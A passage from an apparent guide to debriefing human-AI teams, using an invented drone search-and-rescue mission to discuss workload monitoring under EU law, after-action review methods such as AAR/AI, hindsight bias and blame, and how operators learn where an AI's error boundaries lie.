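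Workload data shouldn't affect pay or promotion. Decisions based on a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong would be unfair, and operators who knew about this use would have a reason to rate every mission as easy. Whether to use the data to judge fitness to serve is a harder question, because a heart recording might show an irregular rhythm that matters for the operator's safety. The team should decide beforehand who would privately tell the operator about such a finding and suggest seeing a doctor. An employer that needs to assess fitness should use a medical examination with its own safeguards, since a workload classifier is not a medical test.

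An operator's consent is doubtful when the person asking also writes their evaluations, and more so in a military unit, where a commander's request can sound like an order. Operators can more realistically refuse if someone outside the chain of command asks, the commander never learns who declined, and those who decline keep the same duties. If the unit can't meet these conditions, it should not describe participation as voluntary.

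### European rules on emotion and health data

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. Under their broad reading, this includes heartbeats, EEG, eye tracking, voice and typing patterns. The workplace ban covers temporary sites and volunteers, so it applies to search teams.

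The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work excludes physical states such as fatigue, so detecting tiredness in pilots to prevent accidents is allowed, but the Act doesn't mention mental workload. A classifier that reports only how much of a person's capacity a task takes is probably outside the ban, but one that uses the same heart signal to report anxiety, frustration or boredom is probably inside it. Many products report "stress" alongside workload, and the European Commission does not accept general monitoring of stress levels as a health or safety measure. The ban does not affect a questionnaire that asks operators how frustrated they were, because no AI infers anything from their bodies.

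Under the narrow safety exception, an employer may measure stress or lack of concentration where it poses a specific danger, as with hazardous machinery, but may not use the data to assess job performance. The exception suits a live warning better than a review held after the danger has passed. The Commission's example of a call centre is more useful for a review. The call centre may use emotion recognition for personal training if personnel managers never see the results and the results can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion.

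The scope of the ban remains unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that signs of fatigue and emotion are easy to confuse, and that the Act doesn't settle whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function. The paper also questions the Commission's broad definition of biometric data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, counts only data that can uniquely identify a person, and if that definition applied, many emotion-recognition systems would fall outside the ban.

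Even a workload measure outside the ban has to comply with the GDPR. Heart or brain recordings can easily reveal someone's state of health, and an employer needs a specific legal ground to process health data, such as explicit consent or occupational medicine. European regulators consider employees' consent unlikely to be freely given in most cases, so a signed form may not be enough. From December 2027, the AI Act will also class systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, which could include a workload classifier. The Act exempts purely military systems, and the GDPR does not cover national security, so a military unit may have to rely on national law or set its own limits.

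### The precedent of flight-data monitoring

Airlines have long collected detailed recordings of their pilots' work under rules against punitive use. The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes* requires operators of aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms to run a non-punitive monitoring programme that protects the sources of the data. In the United States such programmes are voluntary. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using an approved programme's data in enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. According to the PolicyRisk summary *FAA Seeks Renewal for Flight Safety Data Sharing Program* (2026), the United States has 57 existing programmes and 12 new ones.

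Airlines often have one person, whom Sassofia (2016) calls the gatekeeper, remove names from the data before analysts see it. A search team could appoint a gatekeeper too, but if only one operator was on duty, everyone would still know whose heartbeat was recorded. In that case, the gatekeeper could instead control access to the data and release only the minutes the review needs.

The precedent has other limits. Flight data describe an aircraft, and a pilot who flew a bad approach can learn to fly a better one, but nobody can promise a lower heart rate. The American rule also restrains the regulator and not the employer, so a team needs its own written promise from management, which should state its exceptions. EU Regulation 376/2014, as quoted in imibo's *European Union Regulations*, withholds protection for wilful misconduct and for severe disregard of an obvious risk, and a high workload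 reading is neither of these.

### Whether to collect it at all

The best reason to collect workload data is that it can protect the operator. Without it, a team that knows how the search ended may attribute the six minutes to carelessness. Sensors also record periods the operator has forgotten, and on long shifts they can show a gradual change that no single rating would capture.

However, constant monitoring may add to the stress it is meant to detect, as the Commission warns about wearables at work. The recordings can expose health problems, and a later manager may break a promise made by an earlier one. The benefit may also be small. In the invented mission, a slow reply to a routine message by itself puts the chance of overload at 44 percent. Adding a flag from the good classifier with a personal baseline raises it to 89 percent, but a flag from a classifier as weak as the one in the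 aircraft study raises it only to 54 percent. For most teams, that gain is too small to justify recording anyone's heart activity outside a limited trial with a specific question.

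## Running the review meeting

The search team comes to its meeting with a merged timeline, four decisions to discuss, a tested explanation of drone 2's turn and a finding about the operator's workload. A few people prepared this material, and the whole team now has to agree on what the evidence means and what to change.

### Who attends, who leads and how long it takes

The operator has to attend, and so does the leader of the ground search, who was relying on the drones' results. Someone must also be there who can explain what the drones did, either the supplier's engineer or a team member who can read the logs and rerun a decision. Otherwise the others will have to guess at the answers to questions about the AI. A person with the authority to change procedures also needs to attend.

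*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) is named after the conferences where hospital staff review deaths and complications. It proposes that a panel from several disciplines review each clinical AI error or near miss. Under this proposal, AI tools may assist the panel, but people decide how to classify the event and who must correct it.

The operator, the operator's manager and anyone who built the drones should not lead the meeting, because each has an interest in what the review finds. In a small team, a member of another search team can lead it. The leader asks the questions, keeps time and leaves the verdicts to the others. The first Army review leaders found it hard to leave the verdicts to others.

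The team should hold a ten-minute review on the spot as soon as the drones have landed. Its main purpose is to preserve memories, so each person writes down what they expected the drones to do and what surprised them before anyone talks or watches a replay. The review also covers hazards that can't wait. If another team will fly the same drones that night, its operator needs to hear at once that a drone can leave its sector without anyone noticing. The full meeting can follow a day or two later, when the reviewers have merged the logs. After a routine mission with no surprises, the short review may be enough.

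A team without good logs should still meet. According to *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, a detailed technical reconstruction strengthens a review but is not required to complete one.

*Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) provides a rough guide to the meeting's length. In each session, one person worked with a facilitator to assess an AI agent. The introduction took about 30 minutes, the decisions 50 and the closing questions 25. Each person covered eight decisions, with up to 5 to 7 minutes for each. A group needs longer per decision, but a team that knows its drones needs a shorter introduction. The search team could allow an hour: 10 minutes for the rules and the drones' objectives, 16 for drone 2's turn, 8 for each of the other three decisions, and 10 for general lessons.

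### The seven steps of AAR/AI

Mai and colleagues, at Oregon State University, based AAR/AI on a medical version of the Army's review. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) explain in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that the Army's review spreads knowledge within a team, while AAR/AI helps one person learn how an AI agent behaves and judge when to rely on it. The person repeats steps 3 to 6, the inner loop, for each decision. For drone 2's departure from its sector, the steps might go as follows.

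| Step | Question | Search team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will we do this review? | We'll discuss four decisions and stop the replay before each one |
| 2. Explain the AI's objectives | What was the AI's objective? | The planner adds points for a possible find and for new ground, and subtracts points for flying |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What did you expect the AI to do? | Finish its sector |
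| 4. Identify what happened | What did it do? | It turned towards a heat source at 41:01 and left its sector at 41:40 |
| 5. Examine why | Why did it do that? | Operator's guess: the drones chase any heat. Planner: re-checking scored 4.0 points and staying 3.8, which the log rescales to 0.62 and 0.58 |
| 6. Formalize learning from this decision | Would you let the AI make this decision for you? What would you change? | Yes, but the operator must get an alert that stays on the screen |
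| 7. Formalize learning from the whole review | What went well, what didn't, and what should we do differently? | The team answers after all four decisions |

In step 5, people give their own reason before they see the AI's explanation. In the first study, they also noted anything good, bad or interesting on an index card. In step 6, the facilitator asked people whether they would let the AI make these particular decisions, and then whether they would let it make decisions of that kind. The search team might well answer the two questions differently. It could accept this turn, given the scores, and still want the drones to ask before leaving a sector.

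Two changes make the procedure fit a team. AAR/AI is designed for a person who hasn't yet seen the decision, but the operator already knows what drone 2 did. For step 3, the team should use what the operator wrote at the short review and also ask someone who was not watching the drones. AAR/AI also assesses only the AI, so the team should repeat the inner loop for the operator, covering the six minutes before the operator stepped in. The team expected the operator to notice within a minute or so, but the operator took more than five minutes from the boundary crossing, probably because of image checks and radio calls.

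### A controlled experiment

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether AAR/AI helps people find an AI's faults. They recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least 10 hours and had never taken a class in AI. They assigned people by coin flip, 33 to use AAR/AI and 32 to work without it.

Everyone watched a replay of two AI players in a custom game built in StarCraft II. Each player has two bases, one in each lane. The game lasts up to 40 rounds, and in each round a player buys buildings that produce troops or invests in future income. The troops march down their lane and fight whatever they meet. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all the bases survive, the player with the weakest base loses.

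The participants studied two decisions by one of the players. They predicted its next move, watched the move, and then saw a diagram of the futures the AI had considered, with its estimated chance of winning in each. They had to find mistakes in the diagram, which contained ten known faults. Five were wrong predictions of the game's next state, such as a damaged base regaining health, which the rules don't allow. The other five were wrong estimates of who would win. All ten came from the AI's own errors, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot sessions had rarely found the subtle ones.

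Both groups saw the same diagrams. The AAR/AI group had to write what the AI had done, why, and what they would change, both for the whole move and for each problem they reported. They could label the problems, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other group described what the AI had done, then marked and described problems in any order.

A participant could earn two points per fault, one for marking the right place and one for describing the fault correctly. The researchers then calculated

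recall = points / 20

precision = points / (2 × number of reports)

Someone who fully identified two faults in eight reports would have 4 points, a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.25.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall was large (*d* = 1.12, *p* < 0.0001). The difference in precision was smaller and only just significant (*p* = 0.046), but it matters because reporting more problems at random would not have improved precision. More people in the AAR/AI group found each of the ten faults.

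Khanna and colleagues say that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio (5.9), and reading it as a ratio of probabilities overstates the difference. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 8 percent of people find a fault without the process, their odds are 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.087. Multiplying by 5.9 gives odds of 0.51, or a 34 percent chance, which is about four times the original 8 percent. The gain in average recall was smaller, at 0.233 with AAR/AI against 0.080 without it, or about 2.9 times. That is impressive for a set of questions, but AAR/AI users still missed more than three-quarters of the faults on average.

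The experiment tested the questions, the labels and the row-by-row order together, so it can't show which helped. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions, which may explain some of the gain. Their workload ratings were not significantly higher, though 14 of the 65 participants did not complete the workload questionnaire.

The setting also differs from a real review. The participants watched a game they did not play, so they had not relied on the AI and had no mistakes of their own to explain. They worked alone, so no colleague could correct or silence them. The researchers picked the decisions and cut the diagrams to parts that contained known faults. The AI was a small planner that looked two rounds ahead and displayed its predictions. The result therefore applies more readily to drone 2's planner, which also scores its options, than to an agent built on a language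 model.

### Earlier and later studies of AAR/AI

The first study, by Mai and colleagues, had 11 participants and no comparison group. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised. One saw no benefit because experience with strategy games had already made the AI's behaviour seem clear. Several read too much into the diagrams and became certain of the AI's long-term plan, although the AI looked only two rounds ahead. The search team could easily make the same mistake by deciding that drone 2 had been "working its way towards the valley". If that happens, the meeting's leader should ask which log entry shows such a plan.

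Dodge and colleagues added a second study with 22 people. Those who could see the AI's predictions checked them against the following rounds and caught specific errors, such as a wrong forecast of enemy troops. Those who saw only a score for each action mostly objected to the AI's strategy, such as leaving money unspent. Ten of the 21 people whose screens the researchers could analyse never did more than pan and zoom, so whoever prepares the first screen of a replay decides what many people in the room will see.

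Later studies have used AAR/AI more than they have tested it. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) had ten people use it to rank six agents that played a larger version of noughts and crosses. Two people ranked all six correctly. Seven placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst correctly, but the middle ones were harder to tell apart. The researchers dropped step 3 because, for a whole game, the answer was always that the agent should have won. This is a good reason to ask about expectations for one decision at a time.

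*How Far Are We?* (Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest study to real teamwork. Eleven students used ChatGPT to repair and tidy up a computer program, and answered AAR/AI questions before and after each of three tasks. Before the first task, six expected ChatGPT to provide all the information they needed, but afterwards all 11 said it had provided only some. Their answers helped the researchers identify five types of fault, including misunderstood problems and invented functions.

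Pilot participants in that study found the questions burdensome and wrote very little, so the researchers made some of the questions multiple choice. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) also used only some of the AAR/AI questions, to avoid tiring people. A search team would do better to review four decisions using every step than to rush through ten.

None of these later studies compared people who used AAR/AI with people who didn't. The 2022 experiment appears to be the only controlled test of AAR/AI, and nobody has yet run one in which people reviewed an AI they had worked with.

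### Expectations, types of error and successes

The team should write down its expectations before it sees any explanation. Once the screen shows that re-checking scored 4.0 points and staying scored 3.8, the turn looks inevitable, and the operator may no longer remember expecting anything else. The team would then lose its best evidence that the operator's mental model was wrong. If the team has a debrief assistant like Gu and colleagues' tool, the chat window should stay closed until everyone has written down what they expected. The 2022 experiment can't show how much predicting first helps, because both groups did it.

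The team should also separate errors of perception, decision and execution, because they need different remedies. A drone can misread a scene, choose badly from a correct reading, or choose well and then fly badly. People often can't tell which error occurred just by watching. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) showed people videos of a robot that was supposed to throw away a water bottle. In one, the gripper failed to open and pushed the bottle, which is plainly an error of execution. In another, the robot threw away a reusable thermos. A viewer can't tell whether such a robot mistook the thermos for the bottle or recognised it and picked the wrong target.

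With good logs, reviewers can correct the perception and rerun the decision. If drone 2's detector had given the deer a 5 percent chance of being a person, re-checking would have scored

10 × 0.05 − 1.5 = −1.0

Staying scored 3.8 points, so the drone would have stayed. The planner chose sensibly given a poor reading, and the drone flew where the planner sent it. The poor reading may not be a fault either, because errors are common at a confidence of 0.55.

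Some machines can report what type of error they made, but the team should check these reports like any other explanation. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a robot that solved puzzles with a person could explain whether it had frozen, planned badly or failed to grip a piece. Its explanations were bound to be right because the researchers had programmed the failures. After a real failure, a drone may log "navigation error" when the error was of another type.

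The team needs to ask the same questions about successes. Drone 3 climbed over a power line at minute 66, and the team might conclude that the drones avoid power lines. Suppose the log shows that the line was on the drone's map but the camera never detected it. Then the team hasn't learned whether the drones would avoid a line that is missing from the map.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

Everyone in the meeting knows that the hiker turned up in drone 2's sector, 37 minutes after the drone turned away. This knowledge distorts judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people who had learned how a historical event ended considered that ending more likely than did people who had not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly. Jonathan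 Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient survived.

At minute 41, the planner's figures gave a 55 percent chance that the heat source was a person and a 23 percent chance of finding the hiker by staying. In hindsight, finding the hiker by staying feels nearly certain. The team may then call turning toward the heat source a blunder and order the drones never to leave a sector, even for a likely sighting.

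Telling people to ignore the outcome rarely works, so it is better to hide it. The reviewers can show someone from another team only what drone 2 had registered by 41:01 and ask whether the turn was reasonable. If no outsider is available, the team can judge the turn twice, first assuming the heat source was the hiker and then assuming it was a deer. If the verdict changes, the team is judging the outcome rather than the decision to turn.

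This protection matters even more for the operator than for the drone. Anyone who knows where to look can see drone 2's icon cross the line in a paused replay. The reviewers should play those minutes at normal speed, with the radio traffic and the images the operator had to judge. They could also show the same stretch to another operator, without warning, to see how long that person takes to notice the crossing.

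A successful outcome can also hide errors. The team found the hiker, so it may not want to spend eight minutes discussing a volunteer whom drone 1 misclassified as an animal, even though that could be the most dangerous error of the day. Participants in the 2022 experiment had a reason to look for faults because they knew from the start that the AI would lose. A team that has just succeeded has to look for faults without that prompt.

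### Rank and blame

In a mixed team, blame tends to fall on whichever party can't explain its actions, whether or not the other party's explanation is right. If the supplier's engineer is absent, people can say that drone 2 "went rogue" and nobody will object. If the engineer brings a table of scores and the operator can say only "I didn't see it", the operator will look like the cause.

People may also judge the human more harshly than the AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), an expert's failure lowered people's trust in the expert on all three measures but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI. The study did not test whether the two effects differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

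The leader can reduce the problem by asking what information the drone and the operator each had, and what made each one's action reasonable at the time. One person should present the drone's evidence, and another, whom the operator chooses, should help present the operator's. The team should be able to record a cause as "not established". If someone appears to have broken a rule deliberately, the leader should stop that part of the discussion and leave it to a separate process, because people won't speak openly in a meeting that might lead to discipline.

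Rank also makes people hold back. Suppose the search manager had told the operator to take the radio calls. The operator may not want to mention this with the manager in the room, although it could be the main reason for the six minutes. Everyone should write an answer before anyone speaks, and the most senior person should speak last. The supplier's engineer has a kind of rank too, because few others can challenge a technical claim. When the engineer says a setting caused the turn, the team can ask for a rerun with that setting changed.

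### The record of findings

*Reducing Manual Reconstruction in AAR* (Mamula, 2026) describes how, when findings from military exercises lack clear evidence, people repeatedly debate what happened, reviewers interpret the same event differently, and findings are hard to trace when someone needs to revisit them. Each finding should therefore come with its evidence, an owner and the action it leads to, which is either guidance for operators, a change to the AI or its software, or a change to the team's procedures.

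| Finding | Evidence | Change | Owner | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drones may leave a sector for a doubtful heat source | Drone 2's scores at 41:01; reruns at confidences of 0.52 and 0.54 | Tell operators to expect it | Training lead | Operator guidance |
| The operator did not notice drone 2 leave | Screen recording and commands, 41:40 to 47:05 | Boundary alert that stays until someone acknowledges it | Supplier's engineer | AI and software |
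| Image checks and radio calls probably overloaded the operator | Task times; slow reply at minute 43; operator's account | A second volunteer takes the calls | Search manager | Procedures |
| Drone 1 dismissed a volunteer as an animal | Recorded images at 33:15 | Test the detector on more images of people; until then, show operators the heat sources it dismisses | Supplier's engineer | AI and software |
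| The planner's map wrongly showed the ravine as open ground | Comparison of the two maps; 11-minute flight | Correct the map and check it before each mission | Map officer | AI and procedures |
| Whether the detour delayed the rescue | No record of where the hiker was at minute 41 | None | None | Recorded as not established |

A finding for the developer should name the conditions in which the AI failed, because an engineer can't act on a request like "improve the AI's judgement". For example, an imagined user in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?* reviews a lost strategy game and asks the engineers for more training in situations where the AI has large forces in one lane and the enemy has a small advantage in the other.

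The team should also test a proposed change on decisions other than the one that prompted it. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends that debriefs include simulations of alternative actions that account for what everyone else was doing. If someone proposes a higher value for covering ground, the engineer can rerun all 240 logged decisions with the new value and list those that change, including any where the drones would now ignore a heat source worth checking.

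Some AI systems may eventually use a team's findings directly. *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (2026) describes a simulated rescue robot that started with a stored memory of how an earlier team had cooperated. Teams with this robot did better in most rounds than teams whose robot had no such memory. The paper suggests that debriefs could supply these memories, with people overseeing their use, since a memory can also pass on a risky habit such as clearing debris too aggressively.

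For now, most changes to an AI will reach the team weeks later, in a software update. Until the supplier confirms that the drones have the update, the operator guidance has to describe how they behave without it.

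## Learning where the AI teammate is strong and weak

One of the search team's findings is that the drones may leave a sector for a doubtful heat source. A single mission shows that this can happen, but not how often or in what conditions. Operators need to know both because nobody can watch three drones equally closely for 90 minutes, so they have to choose which of the drones' decisions not to check.

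An AI's error boundary separates the situations it handles well from those in which it fails. An operator's mental model of the AI includes a rough idea of where that boundary is. Operators who overestimate the AI accept bad decisions, while those who underestimate it waste time checking good ones.

### What an average hides

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people a card describing an AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The AI was right on 78 percent of images overall, while people working alone averaged 72 percent. But the AI was right on 90 percent of images with more than five traffic lights and only 62 percent of those with one to four. Someone who knew only the two averages would follow the AI on every image, including those with one to four traffic lights, where they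 might do better alone.

The biggest differences on that card are hard to use because anyone who could count the traffic lights wouldn't need the AI. A driver can more easily tell that it is daytime or that there are few pedestrians, but the AI's accuracy in those categories (75 and 76 percent) was close to its average. A search team should look for weaknesses it can describe in terms of conditions the operator knows before deciding, such as light, terrain and season.

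Most people learn about an AI by working with it, and they do so in fits and starts. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which online workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers who accepted the answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could also press a button that computed the correct answer but earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

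4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 0.8

The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

For one worker, Marvin failed only on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began overriding Marvin on small red circles. Then small blue circles caused losses, and the worker began overriding on those too. After a later mistake on another small red circle, the worker connected the cases and overrode Marvin on every small circle from then on. Most of the wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

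An operator who concludes from the deer that "the drones chase deer" may have drawn a similarly narrow rule. The drones might chase any upright warm shape, including a sheep or a sun-warmed tree stump. The opposite mistake would be to stop trusting the drones with heat sources altogether. The operator will also learn more slowly than the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study. Those workers found out after every round whether they had chosen well, but usually nobody checks the heat sources that a drone dismisses.

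People also tend to simplify what they learn. In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, Walsh and Feigh (2023) describe a map-based task in which people judged an AI's performance fairly accurately but sorted it into a few categories instead of placing it on a scale. Walsh and Feigh warn that users may come to see a whole system as good or bad, and then rely too much on systems they see as good and too little on those they see as bad.

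### Simple and consistent boundaries

Bansal and colleagues varied how simple Marvin's error boundary was. Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, in one version and on two, such as red squares and small circles, in another. Workers scored lower when they had two combinations to learn. Their scores also generally fell when each object had more visible features, since there were more possible explanations for each failure.

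The researchers then varied how consistently Marvin failed. When it failed on 85 or 70 percent of the problem objects and on no others, workers still improved with practice, although the inconsistency made learning harder. When it failed on 85 percent of the problem objects and also on 15 percent of the rest, workers hardly improved, and only about half of them chose correctly.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the problem objects, accepting Marvin's answer now earned an average of

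0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

instead of 4, so workers had much less to gain by learning the boundary. The groups were also small, with 25 workers in each condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. That could also have removed people who tried and failed to learn.

The experiments show that two AI systems with the same accuracy can produce different team results. Bansal and colleagues recommend weighing a small loss in an AI's accuracy against the human mistakes that a clearer error boundary would prevent. For example, a drone that mistook every deer for a person would be easier to supervise than one that mistook a third of deer and a few warm rocks. But the evidence is still thin, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

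### Teaching people where the AI fails

A new operator shouldn't have to rediscover every weakness by losing time on real searches. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried teaching with selected examples. Their AI answered questions about short passages of text. The researchers had rigged it to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others. An algorithm picked nine teaching questions, each representing a group of similar ones. For each question, participants went through four steps:

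1. They answered the question or let the AI answer it.
2. They saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. They saw two contrasting examples that marked the limits of the group, along with words typical of it.
4. They wrote a rule for when to use the AI.

Of the 50 people who had this training, 25 wrote accurate rules about the AI, for example that it was bad at a particular topic. They scored 62.8 out of 100 on new questions, compared with 53.5 for the 25 whose rules were wrong, too broad or irrelevant. The people who wrote accurate rules may have been more careful, so the training may not explain the difference.

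Overall, the trained group scored about the same as an untrained group (58.2 and 57.6), although only the untrained group saw the AI's answers during the test. Training helped people recognise questions they could answer well themselves, but it did not stop them from handing over questions that the AI got wrong. Even people with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

Because half the participants couldn't work out the rules, Mozannar and colleagues had software write them for the 2023 traffic-light study. An algorithm found groups of images on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and the algorithm then searched for images that contradicted the description so the model could revise it. One description changed from highways at night in various weather to clear, uncongested highways at night.

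| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after practice and feedback without the written rules | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, after lessons with examples and written rules | 82.6% |
| The same lessons, plus advice on screen during the task | 79.9% |

People did significantly better than those working with the AI without lessons only when their lessons included written rules and they received no on-screen advice. On exam questions with GPT-3.5, the same approach had no effect (74.4 percent with lessons, 75.0 without). The researchers suggest that people could already tell from GPT-3.5's explanations when its answers were uncertain.

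Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam lessons had failed. They proposed two measures of whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

Suppose the search team checks 200 of the drones' judgements about heat sources and finds 20 errors. Of the 30 judgements made at dusk, 12 were wrong and 18 right. The pattern "at dusk" has a coverage of 60 percent, because it includes 12 of the 20 errors, and an error ratio of 0.67, which is the 12 wrong judgements divided by the 18 right ones. Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was 0.5 or more, which means at least one error in every three cases. A rescue team might choose a lower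 threshold because missing a person is serious.

The results suggest that the weaknesses of better models may be harder to teach. On a set of school mathematics problems, five skills met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and together covered 37.6 percent of its errors. Only one skill met it for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2 percent of errors, so someone who had learned that weakness would still be unprepared for nearly nine-tenths of the model's mistakes.

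The earlier lessons may have failed because software methods for discovering the known patterns had mixed success, and the way researchers measured success may also have contributed. In a user study, lessons helped people predict when the model would fail but did not make their final answers more accurate. Someone can know that the AI is about to be wrong without knowing the right answer. For example, an operator who has learned to doubt the drones at dusk may be no better at telling a deer from a person on the screen. The lesson therefore needs to include an action, such as asking for a second image from another angle.

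Knowing an AI's weakness can also help people avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers made an AI fail in specific situations, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of units. People who understood this drew enemies out of that corner before handing over to the AI.

People who are told how an AI works still need to be taught when it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained planted spelling or grammar errors. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but left more errors in their letters.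 The researchers suspect that understanding the system made people overconfident in it. In their eight-person pilot, by contrast, errors appeared in 11 percent of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the added explanation, compared with 22 percent for the others.

None of these experiments tested errors that a current model makes on its own. Stringham and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, and Rismani and colleagues planted the errors. A team working with a newer model can use the same teaching methods but needs to collect its own examples.

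It should also check what its operators believe before and after a lesson. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) lists several methods for this, including prediction tests and "teach-back", in which people explain the system to someone else. An experienced operator could explain the drones to a new volunteer while a colleague compares the explanation with the logs.

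### The capability record

A capability record contains what the team has learned over many missions. The card from the traffic-light study is a good starting point. The supplier may be able to provide the first entries. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) recommends that developers give users "behavior descriptions", details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

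The entries should describe tasks as the AI encounters them. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that if the aircraft's AI is trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area, it may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. For the search team, "stay inside an irregular boundary" would therefore be a more useful entry than "mountain rescue".

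The invented search with the deer took place at dusk. After it, part of the team's record might look like this.

| Task | Conditions | Software | Chances | Successes | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sector only for a person | Daylight | 4.2.1 | 20 missions | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| Leave the sector only for a person | Dusk | 4.2.1 | 1 mission | 0 | 1 | 100% |
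| Recognise a person's heat | Daylight | 4.2.1 | 60 people | 59 | 1 | 8% |
| Recognise a person's heat | Dusk | 4.2.1 | 9 people | 8 | 1 | 43% |
| Avoid a power line that is on the map | Any light | 4.2.1 | 12 lines | 12 | 0 | 22% |
| Avoid a power line missing from the map | Any light | 4.2.1 | 0 lines | 0 | 0 | No evidence |

The flight to the deer counts as a failure in this record, even though the planner chose sensibly given its inputs, because the operator needs to know how often the drones fly out for nothing. The counts should come from every case or a random sample, not from the decisions reviewers picked for discussion.

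The last column gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence. For the 20 daylight missions without a wrong diversion, the team solves

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Drones that made no wrong diversions in 20 daylight missions could still have a true error rate of 14 percent, or about one mission in seven, because at that rate a team would have a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 20. As with the debrief assistant's test questions, the team would need 59 clean missions to bring this upper limit below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent.

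The 14 percent limit may be too optimistic. Suppose a doubtful heat source appeared outside a drone's sector in only 8 of the 20 missions. The drones had no opportunity to make this mistake in the other 12, so the limit should be based on 8 missions, which raises it to 31 percent. The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent and similar to future ones, so twenty flights over the same valley, with the same few animals, are weaker evidence than twenty over different ground.

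Even a large number of daylight missions can't show how the AI teammate performs at dusk. Deer are most active around dawn and dusk, and a warm animal can stand out more in a thermal image once the ground has cooled. Combining the two rows would give one failure in 21 missions, a rate that looks reassuring but doesn't describe performance in either condition.

### Vivid failures and rare conditions

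The team will remember the drones' failure with the deer more readily than the twelve power lines they avoided. One failure in one dusk mission is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 5 to 100 percent, so the team can't tell whether the failure was a fluke or typical at dusk. The operator should watch for it on the next dusk flight, but the team doesn't yet have enough evidence to justify grounding the drones at dusk.

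Researchers have found that people sometimes abandon an algorithm after a small mistake that they would forgive in a human adviser, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. In other studies, people trusted algorithms more than human judgement. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. The 577 participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors planted in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

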